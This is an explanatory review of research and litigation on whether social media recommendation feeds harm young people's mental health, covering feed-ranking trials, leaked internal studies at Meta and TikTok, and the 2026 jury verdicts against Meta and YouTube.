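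People who switched on X's ranked feed became more engaged with the platform, by 0.14 SD, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 SD. People who switched it off didn't shift the other way. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on subjective well-being.

Gauthier and colleagues think the political effect ran in only one direction because the algorithm leads people to follow new accounts, mainly those of conservative activists, which they keep following afterwards. The same could happen with other content. If a ranked feed has led a teenager to follow 50 fitness influencers, a chronological feed will still show her their posts. A trial that only switches ranking off could therefore miss harm that ranking did earlier.

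Bluesky, a smaller network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the whole ranking. *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which participants used an assigned feed and answered weekly surveys. The surveys measured how much toxic politics participants thought the site contained, how they felt about each party and whether they enjoyed using Bluesky, but not their mental health.

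### Making the feed less hostile

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at the same time. The 9,386 adults in the trial installed a browser extension that could reorder, remove or add posts before they appeared. One ranking favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and another also pushed down insults and outrage. Of the other three, one added news, one replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties, and one showed posts that went against political stereotypes.

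Over six months, the new rankings reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 SD on average but had no effect on well-being. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mostly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. The extension worked only on computers, so participants' phones still showed the usual feeds. The researchers had chosen the rankings to improve politics, and a ranking designed to improve mood might do more for well-being.

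Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who helped build the same software, found that hiding hostile posts worsened anxiety and depression. Hiding a similar share of posts at random didn't, so the kind of post mattered. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. The harm was 0.17 SD for people who mostly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mostly used X, but close to zero for those who mostly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than personal ties. The researchers suggest that hostile posts often come from people the user knows or agrees with, so hiding them also removes some social contact.

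This trial is the clearest evidence that changing what a feed contains can affect mental health while people keep using the platform, but it was small and one of its results looks too large. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone gets worse by 0.15 SD, at most about 6% of people can cross any one cut-off. Either the harm fell mainly on people already near the cut-off, or chance exaggerated the result.

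The null result from Stray and colleagues doesn't contradict it, because they averaged over five rankings, and only one was designed to move insults and outrage lower in the feed.

### Short videos without personalisation

Ranking matters more on short-video apps, where it determines nearly everything people see. In a trial on Douyin, *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers gave participants incentives either to switch off personalisation for four weeks or to stop using the app. Those who switched off personalisation used Douyin less even after the four weeks ended. They also felt they worked or studied more efficiently, and thought worse of the app. Those who gave up Douyin went back to using it about as much as before, and their mental health got worse, which surprised the researchers. Neither group's cognitive ability changed.

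If other trials confirm this, switching off personalisation may be a better way to cut down than quitting. The evidence is still limited. *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, which registers a trial with the same design, lists a target of only 250 people in each group.

In the European Union, TikTok users can switch off personalisation. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) used this option in a two-week experiment with 612 people. Problematic use fell, but mental health didn't measurably change. In *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), 88 TikTok users spent a week on their normal feed and then a week on a less personalised one. In the second week they used the app less often and for less time and felt more in control, but enjoyed it less. The study had no comparison group, so taking part may itself explain some of these changes.

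These results fit the two-selves model, in which a change to the feed can make it both more enjoyable and harder to put down. They also suggest that personalisation contributes to compulsive use, and surveys link distress more strongly to compulsive use than to hours spent. But two weeks may be too short for a drop in compulsive use to improve mood.

### The celebrities who told people to go to bed

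Even a tiny change to ranking can affect how long people stay on an app. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a campaign on one of China's largest short-video apps. In spring 2022, 28 actors, singers and other celebrities recorded friendly clips, mostly under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the app added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 am. The bonus ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so the campaign changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user gets in a day.

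The campaign kept people up at night. During the campaign week, the group with the bonus spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 am than the control group, and 2.18% more time on it overall. Total use stayed about 1% higher for another six weeks, and night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

The researchers think the clips worked as accidental exploration. If the recommender system had underestimated a user's interest in celebrities, watching a clip to the end would correct the mistake, and the system would start recommending other videos that fans of celebrities tend to watch. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, the share about anime was 2.5% higher, and the share about books was 2.4% lower.

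The app chose the groups at random, so the rise in use is convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6% after the campaign, far less than games, which is odd if the system had just learned that users liked celebrities. The effect is also surprisingly large for a single clip. Only 18% of the group with the bonus saw a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. If the clips caused the whole increase, they raised night use by 93% among the people who saw one because of the bonus. The researchers also considered whether the clips advertised celebrity content, which could increase demand without the system learning anything. However, a passing novelty would be unlikely to change the mix of videos for two months.

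The study measured use, not sleep or mood. Still, if feeds harm teenagers partly by keeping them awake, the study shows that ranking can be part of the cause. It also shows that a company can't assume a well-meant change will have the intended effect.

### What the companies' own tests found

Companies can run far larger tests than outside researchers. According to the industry workshop, ranking changes usually shift well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months, and Cunningham and colleagues report the same for other broad measures, such as political polarisation. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its new ranking for "meaningful social interactions" with the previous one, which it had kept for some users for six months, and found no difference in general well-being.

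If the two groups were equal in size, a survey that large could reliably detect a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations. But the survey compared two feeds that both relied heavily on predicted engagement. If both feeds did the same harm, their users would be equally unhappy and the survey would show no difference between them.

Participants in the workshop warned against treating such null results as proof that platforms have no effect. One reason is that changing one person's feed, like one person leaving a platform, may do less than changing everyone's. These tests change the feeds of scattered users, while people who make posts keep making whatever the main ranking rewards. If every teenager's feed stopped favouring extreme diets, fewer people might make videos about them, but these tests could not detect that.

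The participants did think companies could change specific experiences. One platform said it could reduce strangers' unwanted contact with teenagers, but found it quite difficult to raise teenagers' general well-being.

### How much could these trials have missed?

A rough formula gives the smallest effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting, in SD:

Smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

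Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The table applies the formula to three of the trials, assuming that the Masciantonio and Gugushvili trials each had groups of equal size and that the 3,739 people who answered Stray and colleagues' last survey were divided in the same proportions as the full sample.

| Trial | People compared | Smallest detectable effect (SD) |
|---|---|---|
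| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 0.16 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 0.09 |
| Masciantonio and Gugushvili | 612 | 0.23 |
| Stray and colleagues, all five rankings | 3,739 | 0.10 |

Researchers who also measure mood before the trial can detect effects perhaps a third smaller. Even then, the smallest effect that most of these trials could detect is larger than the improvement from leaving Facebook (0.060 SD) or Instagram (0.041 SD) in 2020. So even if ranking caused all of the average harm that people escape by leaving, most of these trials would probably miss it. They do make a large average effect on adults unlikely, at least over a few weeks or months.

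An effect on a small group would be harder still to find. Suppose a feed makes one user in 20 worse by 0.5 SD and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.025 SD, and a trial would need about 50,000 people to detect it. If researchers could identify the vulnerable users in advance, for example people recovering from an eating disorder, they could detect the same harm with about 130 such users. Workshop participants disagreed about how often ranking changes affect people differently depending on their age, their country or how much they use the app. Several platforms had often seen this, while others thought it was fairly rare.

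A two-week trial may also be too short to show the full effect of a new feed, because people take time to adjust to it. When Facebook tested a mostly chronological feed in 2018, time spent had fallen by only 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

### The missing trial with minors

No published randomised trial appears to have changed the ranking of minors' feeds and measured their mental health. The closest evidence is a natural experiment, Instagram's introduction of a ranked feed in 2016. *The Dark Side of Social Media* (Mandile, 2025) used Dutch surveys that followed the same people before and after the change, and compared Instagram users with users of other platforms. It found that the change harmed teenagers' mental health, apparently by encouraging unfavourable comparisons with others. It also found that the result didn't come from teenagers becoming more willing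 to report problems.

This is the most direct evidence that ranking itself harms teenagers, but it depends on nothing else having changed for Instagram's users at the same time. Instagram launched Stories, which disappear after a day, in August 2016, two months after the ranked feed reached everyone. Stories could also have encouraged comparison, and the two effects would be hard to separate in yearly surveys. Twitter began ranking its feed in the same year, so the study may underestimate the effect of ranking if some people in the comparison group used Twitter. Instagram's feed at the time only reordered posts from accounts people followed, so the result may not apply to a feed of strangers' videos.

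Some registered trials come close to filling the gap. *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation* (2025) planned to divide about 900 undergraduates into four groups for the four weeks before their exams. One group would switch off algorithmic recommendations, another would have a compulsory time limit, a third would have both changes and the last neither. This design could separate the effect of seeing different videos from the effect of seeing fewer. The outcomes include mental health, sleep, attention in class and grades.

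In *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, Solheim and Wang (2026) plan to show at least 1,000 women aged 18 to 26 up to 40 TikTok videos over ten minutes. Some women will see weight-loss videos mixed with neutral ones, and others will see body-positive videos. The researchers will then measure body image and mood. They will also test whether women can skip the kinds of video they said they would pay to avoid. An earlier field experiment prompted the study by finding that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity. Because the women will spend only ten minutes in a simulated feed, the study can detect immediate effects but not the effects of a real feed that adapts to someone over months.

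Trials with younger people tend to restrict social media use without changing the ranking. *Does Social Media Impact Adolescent Mental Health?* (2023), for example, describes a plan to limit use among 500 adolescents.

The effect of ranking on teenagers is hard to study partly because the browser extensions that let researchers rearrange a feed without a company's help don't work in phone apps, where teenagers do most of their scrolling. Masciantonio and Gugushvili avoided this problem by using TikTok's own setting to change the feed, and researchers could do the same with European teenagers if their parents agreed. The companies could study the question more easily, because several already keep some users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years and could survey any teenagers among them.

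## What did the companies know, and why did concern come late?

The companies have asked teenagers how their apps make them feel. By the end of 2019, teenage girls were telling Instagram's researchers that the app made them feel worse about their bodies. The public learned of this about two years later, and another finding took five years to become public. Most of this research was too weak to show that the apps cause mental illness, but it gave the companies good reason to investigate further.

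| Research | When the company had it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram on teenagers and body image | 2019–2021 | September 2021 |
| Facebook on leaving the app (Project Mercury) | 2020 | November 2025 |
| Instagram's survey of bad experiences | Summer 2021 | November 2023 |
| TikTok on compulsive use | Unclear | October 2024 |
| Instagram on what teenagers unhappy with their bodies saw | 2023–24 school year | October 2025 |

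### Instagram's research on teenage girls

Instagram's researchers presented two studies internally in the autumn of 2019. For one, they interviewed 40 teenagers in the United States and Britain and surveyed about 2,600 more. For the other, they surveyed more than 22,000 people of all ages in six countries about hard experiences such as loneliness. One slide was headed "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls".

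In March 2020, the researchers warned that Instagram's Explore page, where software picks the posts, could send users deep into harmful content. They also thought that comparing themselves with others harmed teenagers more on Instagram than on TikTok or Snapchat, because Instagram focuses on bodies and lifestyles. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made these findings public in The Wall Street Journal. The reporters' source was Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who had copied thousands of internal documents.

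Until then, Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, had given a more reassuring account. Jonathan Haidt, who visited the headquarters in January 2020 to discuss teenagers' mental health, told the Journal that nobody suggested to him that the company had research showing a problem. In May 2021, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research that August, the company declined to hand it over.

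Facebook replied that the Journal had misread the slides. Writing for the company, Raychoudhury (2021) pointed out in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the "one in three" were girls who had already said they had body image problems. Of those girls, 22% said Instagram made the problem better and 45.5% said it made no difference. On the other 11 issues, including loneliness and anxiety, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

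The sample was also small. Facebook explains in its notes on the slides that the survey randomly assigned people different questions, so fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the one about body image. With 150 answers, the margin of error on "one in three" is about 7.5 percentage points either way. The gap between the girls who felt worse and those who felt better could be due to chance.

A second headline finding also rests on a small number of people. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram, which amounts to 16 people in a sample of about 2,600. The researchers also wrote that teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. But they had recruited the 40 interviewees for their negative experiences, and Facebook notes that the interview guide asked how social media might make someone's mental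 health worse.

These criticisms are fair, and two of the researchers told the Journal that some samples were small and that cause was unclear. However, the same faults undermine the company's reassuring figures, which come from the same surveys. The criticism of small samples also doesn't apply to later work. In 2021, Facebook surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched their answers to records of how long they spent on Instagram and what they saw there. Outside researchers had been asking for this kind of data for years.

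### Project Mercury

In 2020, Facebook worked with the survey company Nielsen to test what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. US school districts suing the company found the study among documents it had to give them and described it in a court filing in November 2025.

The districts allege that Meta cancelled further work and blamed the result on negative media coverage, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One employee allegedly insisted the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another compared staying silent to tobacco companies keeping quiet about cigarettes. The districts also say Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

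Meta says it stopped the study because the method had failed. In a statement that Legal Reader quotes, a Meta spokesman said the study was a pilot to test whether the design could keep participants' expectations from influencing the results, and that the design couldn't do so.

This is a weakness of deactivation studies, and Mercury's number of participants and effect size aren't public. But its result was probably in the right direction, since the much larger trial before the 2020 election guarded better against such expectations and also found a slight improvement. Meta had no power to block publication of that trial, which counts against the idea that it suppressed all such evidence. But the results weren't published until 2025, and the participants were adults. If Meta thought its pilot was flawed in 2020, it could have run a better one with teenagers.

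### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Arturo Béjar led Facebook's engineering work on user safety until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram. He thought the company was measuring the wrong thing, because it counted posts that broke its rules when much of what upset people was within the rules. For example, a stranger had told his 16-year-old daughter to "get back to the kitchen" after she posted a video about cars.

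His team helped create a survey in which a random sample of users answered questions about five of 22 possible problems. Instagram (2024), a set of slides that became a court exhibit, shows that 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about in the past week. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Boys of that age were more likely than girls to have been bullied (14.4% versus 8.6%).

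On 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified to Congress, Béjar emailed Mark Zuckerberg. He wrote that 51% of users had had "a bad or harmful experience" in a week, that only 1% of them reported it and that Instagram removed the content in 2% of those reports. The 51% doesn't measure only serious harm, because the 22 problems it covers include seeing too many ads and having the app crash.

Some of the email's figures for teenagers were also too high because they covered only those who had reported at least one problem (Béjar, 2023, *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*). Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 54.1% had done so, so multiplying the figures for that age group by 0.541 gives rough estimates for the whole group.

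| Experience in the past week, ages 13–15 | Figure in the email | Share of all users that age |
|---|---|---|
| Felt worse about themselves because of others' posts | 39.4% | about 21% |
| Received unwanted sexual advances | 24.4% | about 13% |
| Were bullied | 21.8% | about 12% |

The lower figures are still alarming, since they cover a single week, but they aren't all evidence against recommendation feeds. Among users of any age who received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it had happened in private messages. Feeds are a more likely cause of the unfavourable comparisons, because in 64.9% of those cases the user didn't know the person who had posted.

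Béjar told a Senate hearing in November 2023 that executives had ignored his warnings (Fortune, 2023). Rappler quotes him as saying they did "essentially nothing in response". Meta answered that surveys like his had led it to add features such as warnings on hurtful comments. Béjar repeated his criticism at a trial in Oakland, California, in August 2026, testifying that the company put user numbers before child safety (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*).

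### TikTok and compulsive use

More than a dozen US states sued TikTok in October 2024. Kentucky's lawyers had blacked out the passages that drew on TikTok's internal documents, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found that they could copy and read the hidden text. In one passage, TikTok staff had written that compulsive use correlated with weaker memory and analytical skills, less empathy and more anxiety. According to the documents, a new user forms a habit after watching 260 videos.

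Kentucky's investigators reasoned that because some TikTok videos last only eight seconds, a user could watch 260 of them in under 35 minutes and become "addicted". This overstates the evidence because forming a habit isn't the same as becoming addicted, and many videos are longer. The passage about memory reports only a correlation, and the published extracts don't show who took part or how TikTok measured compulsive use.

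The extracts are stronger evidence about how TikTok judged its safety tools. In a test, a time-limit reminder for teenagers reduced average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. TikTok kept the tool and judged its success partly by whether media coverage improved public trust. The company replied that the states had picked misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context, and it pointed to protections such as its default screen-time limit for under-18s.

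Instagram had made a similar decision about hiding like counts, a change that hadn't improved well-being in its test. Wells and colleagues report that executives recommended the feature to Zuckerberg partly because parents and the press would welcome it. Instagram introduced it as an option in May 2021, and Mosseri publicly acknowledged that it hadn't changed much about how people felt.

TechSpot reports that Snapchat employees had also acknowledged in emails that Snapstreaks, which reward friends for messaging every day, encouraged compulsive use among teenagers. Snapstreaks don't depend on a recommender system.

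### An inquest and two official reports

In Britain, the issue became prominent through the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London who killed herself in November 2017. Her father spoke publicly in January 2019 about the material she had seen on Instagram, and within weeks the company banned graphic images of self-harm.

The inquest in September 2022 had a record of one teenager's activity, which researchers rarely get. In her last six months, Molly had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram. About 2,100 of them (13%, or nearly 12 a day) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. The coroner found that algorithms had sometimes supplied such material without her asking for it. He concluded that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content", and that this content had contributed to her death in more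 than a minimal way. A Meta executive who was shown posts in court said most were safe for teenagers, but apologised for some that had broken the rules.

The inquest established that a feed could deliver such posts to a depressed child in large amounts. Because it examined only one death, it couldn't show how many teenagers see similar posts without coming to harm. Three years later, audits and Meta's leaked study of body image, which Reuters reported in 2025, gave a fuller picture of which users see which posts.

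In May 2023, the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, issued an advisory on social media and young people's mental health. He accepted that social media had benefits, but wrote that nobody could yet conclude it was safe enough for children and adolescents. He warned that those who used it for more than three hours a day had twice the risk of poor mental health. That figure came from a survey of about 6,600 American adolescents over a year, and has the usual weaknesses of such studies. In June 2024, he asked Congress to require a warning label on social media.

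A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, was more cautious in December 2023, finding that the research didn't support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. It also recommended design standards and better access to company data. The Shorenstein Center's *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) notes that Murthy, too, had asked companies to share data with independent researchers. He and the committee disagreed less about the state of the evidence than headlines suggested, and differed mainly over what to do while it was incomplete.

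### Why did it take so long?

The best-supported explanation is that outside researchers couldn't get the data. In 2018 Facebook announced a project to share some, but CJR reports that researchers received very little and that some of it was seriously flawed. The company also disabled some researchers' accounts. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) attributes part of the difficulty to privacy concerns and legal obligations. These obstacles are real, since a record of what someone has watched can reveal a lot about them. But companies and academics were able to overcome them in the 2020 election studies. The project's independent observer told Tech Policy Press that the work was rigorous but that Meta had set the agenda.

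Researchers lacked data on what people saw, so most asked people how long they spent online, which made the results less informative. Facebook benefited from this weakness when its executives publicly cited University of Oxford studies that found little correlation between social media use and depression. Andrew Przybylski, who led those studies, complained to the Journal that people talked about Instagram as if it were a drug, but "we can't study the active ingredient". Facebook held the data that could have tested whether his findings missed something.

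Researchers were also cautious, with good reason, because surveys, and later trials with adults, found small average effects. Mosseri's "quite small" may have been accurate for the average user. The small averages help explain why scientists didn't raise the alarm sooner, but not why companies that had evidence about struggling teenagers kept it private.

Scholars had also seen earlier alarms come to little. In a 2020 paper on the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", Amy Orben describes an American paediatrician who concluded in 1941 that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben argues that researchers start again with each new technology and take years to produce useful evidence. Memories of earlier alarms influenced the debate, but there is little evidence that they delayed any particular study or policy. Those alarms are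 also an imperfect guide to recommendation feeds, because radio stations couldn't track each listener's behaviour and use it to choose what would keep that person listening.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 probably delayed disclosure in the United States. It protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so courts tended to dismiss lawsuits before the companies had to hand over internal documents. From 2023, judges let some claims about the design of the apps proceed, and those cases brought Project Mercury to light. Section 230 explains less of the earlier delay, since Haugen's disclosures came from a leak, and it can't explain why other countries were slow.

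The last explanation, that companies measured engagement every day and well-being only occasionally, is mostly right. One exception is that from 2020 Facebook ran a continuous survey about problems such as bullying, nudity and hate speech, with a dashboard that showed daily changes. The survey focused on content that might break the rules and had no question about whether people felt worse about themselves, so Béjar's colleagues built another one.

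More measurement might not have been enough, because some proposals failed when they threatened engagement. A former Meta data scientist told the Oakland jury that the company rejected a plan to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because it would affect core metrics. Only about two in a thousand teenagers used the optional version (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*). Another former researcher told the Journal that her team stood "directly between people and their bonuses". Both accounts come from critics of the company, but they fit the documents better than the idea that nobody had thought to ask about harm.

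A senior Meta analyst gave a different reason for secrecy. He told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research because people would misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The confusion over "one in three" partly supports him, but readers would have been less likely to misunderstand the figure if Facebook had published it in 2019 with the sample size and the question. Meta also tried to influence the academic debate. Its staff set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Haidt, according to documents described in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

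### Did officials act too early?

Some researchers, such as Candice Odgers, think concern was greater than the evidence justified and drew attention away from other causes of distress. The Shorenstein Center's *Democracy and Internet Governance Initiative (DIGI)* lists studies by four research groups, including Przybylski's, that found little evidence of a link between social media and mental health. If Murthy was claiming to know that social media had caused the national rise in depression, the critics are right that he lacked the evidence.

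But he could issue a warning without claiming that. *Social media is harming adolescents* (Haidt and Rausch, 2026) separates the historical question of what caused the rise from the "product safety question" of whether social media is reasonably safe for children. Regulators don't usually wait for a national increase in injuries before they ask a toy manufacturer for its test results. The comparison is imperfect, because social media also helps many teenagers and a warning could lead parents to cut an isolated child off from friends. Still, a company is in a weak position to ask for stronger proof if it holds some of the relevant evidence. Project Mercury was three years old when Murthy and the National Academies committee published their conclusions in 2023, but neither could take it into account.

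## What have the courts decided?

In 2026, lawyers suing the companies showed juries some of this internal research. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ruled against Meta, and the next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Most of the big cases since then have settled. The Los Angeles verdict is the closest a jury has come to deciding whether feeds make young people ill, but the jurors had to ignore what the feeds had shown the woman, and their decision was only about her.

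### Why plaintiffs sue over design

Section 230 usually prevents a teenager who becomes ill after watching diet videos from suing the app for showing them. The First Amendment can also block such a suit, because choosing what to publish can be a form of protected speech.

The plaintiffs therefore argue that the companies built a dangerous product and failed to warn people about it, as they might if suing over a car with faulty brakes. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that the lawyers in Los Angeles compared infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters to a "digital casino". An endless feed is hard to leave whether it shows diet videos or cookery lessons, so in principle a jury can judge the design without judging the posts. A company could also add a warning without removing any posts.

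Ranking is harder to classify because it involves both an engineering task, predicting how long someone will watch a video, and a choice about whose speech to show. US appeals courts have disagreed about which matters more. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended videos of a dangerous challenge. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled that the recommendations were TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 didn't protect them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the federal appeals court in Richmond ruled that sorting users' posts with an algorithm is part of publishing them, so Section 230 applied.

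Even if the Philadelphia court is right, plaintiffs may lose because the First Amendment protects a company's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated choosing posts according to a platform's own standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' behavior is also protected. Feeds that rank posts by engagement come close to this, although in practice they also apply company rules about things like gore.

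Courts have also differed in how they treat claims about feed design. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees many of the cases, ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims that the companies should have given feeds an end or stopped using algorithms to promote addictive use. She allowed other claims, including those about weak parental controls and age checks. In the Los Angeles state court, however, the jury heard arguments about endless feeds.

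### Kaley's case

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, known as Kaley or K.G.M., was 20 at trial. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9 or 11 (news reports differ), although Instagram's minimum age is 13. She testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long", withdrew from friends and family, and went to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had received. She said she developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, as she compared herself with others and altered her photos with beauty filters.

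Over about five weeks, jurors heard from Kaley, therapists, engineers and executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, and saw internal documents. Meta and Google argued that there was no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness. They also offered abuse at home as another explanation for Kaley's problems, citing medical records that described emotional and physical abuse. Meta added that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause.

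YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that, according to YouTube's data, Kaley had spent an average of about a minute a day on Shorts. That is a good answer to any claim that Shorts harmed her, but a weaker one to her claims about her childhood, because she was about 15 when Shorts reached the United States.

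Because of Section 230, the court instructed jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos Kaley had seen. This must have been hard, because how she felt when she compared herself with other people presumably depended on which people she saw, and few children would scroll all day through posts that bored them. The jury also heard about several features together, so its verdict can't show how much harm ranking did. If Kaley joined Instagram at 9, she was using it before it introduced its ranked feed in 2016.

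After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. It decided that they knew their platforms were dangerous or likely to be dangerous for minors, and hadn't adequately warned users. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and ten consistently did. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation. It added $3 million in punitive damages after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It held Meta 70% responsible, so Meta's share of the total is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million.

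### What "substantial factor" means

Kaley's lawyers had to prove that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, but not that social media was the only cause or even the main one. California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would think had contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. A juror could therefore accept that abuse at home had damaged Kaley's mental health and still find against Meta.

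In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff has to show only that her claim is more likely true than not. Scientists usually want stronger evidence before they say that one thing causes another, partly because they can wait for another study, while a jury has to decide with the evidence it has.

A plaintiff can win without showing that a product harms people on average. Penicillin, for example, helps most people who take it but can kill a patient with a severe allergy. If a doctor ignored the allergy, the patient's family could win in court. They would need evidence that penicillin can cause such a reaction, which lawyers call general causation, and that it did so in this case, which they call specific causation. Research on social media is most useful for assessing general causation.

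Research can also help with the second, but only roughly. Suppose heavy use raises the risk of depression. The chance that a depressed heavy user would have been well with lighter use is then:

Chance that heavy use made the difference = (risk with heavy use − risk with light use) ÷ risk with heavy use

In the Melbourne study of pupils aged 12 to 13, the risk of high depressive symptoms was about 26% for girls who used social media heavily and 15% for girls who used it lightly. Even if social media caused the whole difference, the chance that it caused a particular heavy user's high symptoms would be 11 ÷ 26, or about 42%. For boys, the risks were about 13% and 6%, so the chance would be about 54%. On these figures alone, a boy could show that social media more likely than not caused his symptoms, but a girl couldn't, even though the study estimated more extra cases among girls.

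The Melbourne estimates are too uncertain to decide a case on their own. The formula also leaves out people who would have been depressed anyway but became more depressed, which is close to what Kaley claimed. Jurors have evidence about the individual as well. A girl's chance of winning should be lower than 42% if her symptoms started years before she had a phone, and higher if they started after she began scrolling all night.

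The verdict doesn't prove an average effect either. By her own account, Kaley's use was extreme and began very early, so her experience is a poor guide to a typical teenager's. Even if the companies had harmed all the thousands of people suing them, the average effect across millions of users could still be close to zero. For the same reason, the small average effects in trials and surveys don't show that the jury was wrong about her.

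### New Mexico's case against Meta

The New Mexico verdict involved far more money but has less to do with feeds. The state accused Meta of failing to protect children on its apps from sexual predators and of misleading the public about how safe those apps were. The jury found thousands of violations of consumer protection law, and each counted towards the $375 million penalty. A company can break such a law by making false claims about safety, so the state didn't have to prove that a feed had made anyone depressed.

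In a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled in August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community as a whole. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, mostly for treatment services for young people, according to Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). This ruling is closer to a finding about a population than Kaley's verdict was, but it doesn't show how the average child is affected.

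The judge also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18, as AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports. British 15- to 17-year-olds average 36 minutes a day on Instagram, so the limit would affect only the heaviest users. Meta has said it will appeal.

### Appeals and settlements

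In June, the Los Angeles judge refused to overturn Kaley's verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July. YouTube is challenging the verdict too, according to *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict* (So, 2026). The table shows what happened to the main cases that were due for trial after Kaley's.

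| Plaintiff | Defendants | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | Meta, TikTok, Snap, YouTube | Settled in May for $27 million, before trial |
| Florida teenager (Los Angeles) | Meta, TikTok, Snap, YouTube | Settled with three companies and dropped his claims against Meta in July, before trial |
| Four states (Oakland) | Meta | Settled on 26 August, in the second week of the trial |
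| Tennessee (Nashville) | Meta | Settled on 26 August, during the trial |
| Two teenagers (Los Angeles) | Meta, TikTok, Snap, YouTube | Settled by 2 November, before opening statements |

The August agreement is by far the largest. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, the four states in Oakland, were among 29 that sued Meta in 2023. They accused it of deliberately designing addictive features, hiding the harm from the public and collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Gonzalez Rogers had mostly refused to decide the case without a trial, according to Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*, and had arranged for an advisory jury, whose verdict wouldn't have bound her.

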